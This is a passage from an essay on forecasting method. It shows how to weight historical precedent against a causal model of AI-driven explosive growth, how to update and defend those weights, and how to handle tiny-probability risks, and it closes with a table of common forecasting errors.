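| 10% | 90% | 36.2% |

Shifting 10 percentage points of weight between the precedent and the causal model changes the forecast by 3.8 points. Nearly all of the 13.4 per cent forecast comes from the causal model, so it isn't worth arguing about whether the precedent gives 1 per cent or 2. Halving the causal model's figure to 20 per cent would lower the forecast to 7.4 per cent.

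Kahneman and Tversky's procedure gives the same result if ρ, the correlation between an expert's past predictions and the outcomes, is 0.3. Nobody has a comparable record for models of transformative AI, so the 30 per cent used here is a judgement.

A forecaster should average the two methods' probabilities rather than their predicted outcomes. If precedent suggests growth of 2 per cent and the causal model predicts 30, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted average is 10.4 per cent, which neither method predicts. A planner would find it more useful to know that growth will probably stay near 2 per cent but might be near 30.

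A forecaster who divides 100 per cent of the weight between two models also assumes that one of them is right. A more careful forecaster might put 60 per cent on the precedent, 25 on the causal model and 15 on the possibility that both are wrong, and guess that the event has a 10 per cent chance in that last case. The combined forecast is then 12.7 per cent, barely different from 13.4. The difference would be larger if the two models gave similar, extreme answers.

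### Updating the weights

New evidence should move weight towards whichever model made that evidence more likely. Suppose an AI laboratory keeps its chips and staff constant and finds that each improvement in its software arrives faster than the last. The causal model had given this a 30 per cent chance and the precedent model 10 per cent, so it was three times likelier under the causal model. To update, the forecaster multiplies each weight by how likely its model made the evidence:

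precedent: 70 × 1 = 70
causal model: 30 × 3 = 90

These add up to 160, so the new weights are 70/160 and 90/160, or about 44 and 56 per cent. If the models' own forecasts stay the same, the combined forecast rises from 13.4 to 23.4 per cent.

If the laboratory had looked for this acceleration and not found it, the weights would have moved only to 75 and 25, and the forecast to 11.5 per cent. Finding nothing had a 70 per cent chance under the causal model, so that result would count only slightly against it. Evidence that is equally likely under both models, such as another rise in test scores, shouldn't change the weights.

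A forecaster can easily count the same evidence more than once. If the laboratory described its result in a paper, a press release and an interview, and the forecaster multiplied by three each time, the weight on the causal model would rise to 92 per cent.

### Setting the weights

How much weight a precedent deserves depends partly on the number of past cases, but more on whether the same causes still apply. A record of 117 bridges and tunnels deserves more trust than one of four growth eras. To account for causes, the forecaster can use the probability that the old outcome didn't depend on the changed parameter as a first estimate of the precedent's weight. For economic growth, this means judging whether growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra researchers, and whether AI would restore that link.

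The length of the argument matters for the causal model. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses an example from Robin Hanson. He listed ten propositions that together support paying to have one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 to 11 per cent chance that all ten are true. If the probability of even one proposition should have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the true figure is far lower. Overlooked conditions usually make a plan look better than it is, so correcting for them tends to move a forecast back towards the base rate.

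Counting the steps in a causal argument can also make its conclusion seem less likely than it is, because some arguments have more than one route to the same conclusion. Growth might accelerate because AI workers are cheap or because AI speeds up research. If each route had an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 51 per cent.

A forecaster can use more than one precedent and more than one causal model. Luke Muehlhauser suggests combining several reference classes and then adjusting for what is known about the particular case. He calls this "model combination and adjustment," and GiveWell cites it as similar to its own idea. Someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and her own liking for Asian food. If she then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, she should expect the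 reviews to be a poor guide to her dinner, because they depend on a basic parameter, the reviewers' normal sense of taste, that the fruit has changed for her.

### The objection that the weights are made up

No survey or experiment establishes that a theory of AI-driven growth should get a 30 per cent weight. Critics can fairly object that the resulting forecast looks precise but depends on a guess, and that two people with opposite views of history will choose opposite weights.

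*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against launching it. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate when doing nothing is one of the choices. Someone who uses only the precedent gives it a weight of 100 per cent, and should explain that choice too.

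This reply justifies using weights but not trusting them to the nearest percentage point. Often forecasters only need to know the weight at which a decision would change. If a government would act on a chance above 10 per cent, the causal model in the growth example needs a weight of at least 21 per cent. Two officials who give it weights of 30 and 60 per cent would both act, so they don't need to settle their difference. They would need to if their weights were 15 and 30 per cent, because only the higher weight would justify acting. Forecasters should also write down their weights, like their reference classes, before they calculate the result.

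### When a low-weight model decides what to do

A forecaster can think a model is probably wrong and still act on it. Suppose a government could spend £2 billion on preparing for explosive growth, which would save £50 billion if such growth came. If the chance is 2 per cent, as precedent suggests, the expected saving is £1 billion and the preparation isn't worth its cost. At the combined forecast of 13.4 per cent, it is £6.7 billion. The government breaks even at a 4 per cent chance, so it should prepare if it gives the causal model a weight of just over 5 per cent or more.

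Working scientists may find this unnatural. In everyday research they often dismiss an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being right, as *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* observes, but when they want to exclude a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high. Kent calculated that a RHIC risk limit of two in 100 million over ten years, which physicists had called safe, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The first version of the Brookhaven review had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although it allows up to 600,000. Its authors withdrew such comments after Kent criticised them. He stressed that these figures were upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it.

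The obvious objection is that this way of deciding rewards extravagant stories. Someone who makes the imagined loss a thousand times larger can justify the same response with a thousandth of the weight. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by promising an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver.

GiveWell limits how much any uncertain argument can affect a decision. Under its approach, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more influence than a shaky argument that it is ten times as important. Supporters have to make the argument more reliable to increase its influence. This protects a charity that compares many speculative proposals, but it would also limit the influence of a warning that was uncertain but true. GiveWell values following a single argument to a surprising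 conclusion as a way to find new ideas, but it prefers to weigh several perspectives when it acts.

Ord and colleagues considered whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. On this view, an extravagant story deserves attention only if it includes a mechanism that makes disaster more likely after one choice than after the other. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the problem of tiny probabilities hardly arises for AI, because the chances of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. People do claim such chances, but sceptics dispute them, so the weight given to them still has to be defended.

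A mechanism and a weight of several per cent are enough to justify modest precautions but not unlimited ones, because the same calculation must include the precautions' costs and any harms they may cause.

### Common errors

The table lists mistakes that forecasters make with precedents, with causal models and in combining the two.

| Error | How it appears in a text | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the chance that the argument is flawed | "The risk is one in a billion", with no allowance for error | Estimate the chance of a flaw from similar arguments, and add the risk that would remain |
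| Treating a limit as an estimate | "Below 2 per cent" becomes "2 per cent" later on | Keep the word "below", and give a separate best guess |
| Choosing the reference class to fit the answer | One class appears, with no mention of others | State the test for membership first, and report the results for several classes |
| Extending a trend past a changed cause | "On trend", with no account of what drove the trend | Name the cause and check that it can continue |
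| Claiming novelty without a cause | "This time is different" | Name what has changed, which way it pushes, and what would prove the claim wrong |
| Treating survival as proof of safety | "Nothing has gone wrong so far" | Look for cases whose failure people would have lived to see |
| Losing track of a long argument | Every step is "likely", and so is the conclusion | Multiply the chances, and look for independent routes to the conclusion |
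| Counting evidence twice | Several reports of one result, or several precedents from one set of data | Group the evidence by its origin and count each group once |
| Averaging outcomes | A middling forecast that neither model supports | Give each outcome with its own probability |
| Letting the stakes replace the evidence | "Even if the chance is tiny, we can't risk it" | Ask for a mechanism, and count the risks of the precaution too |
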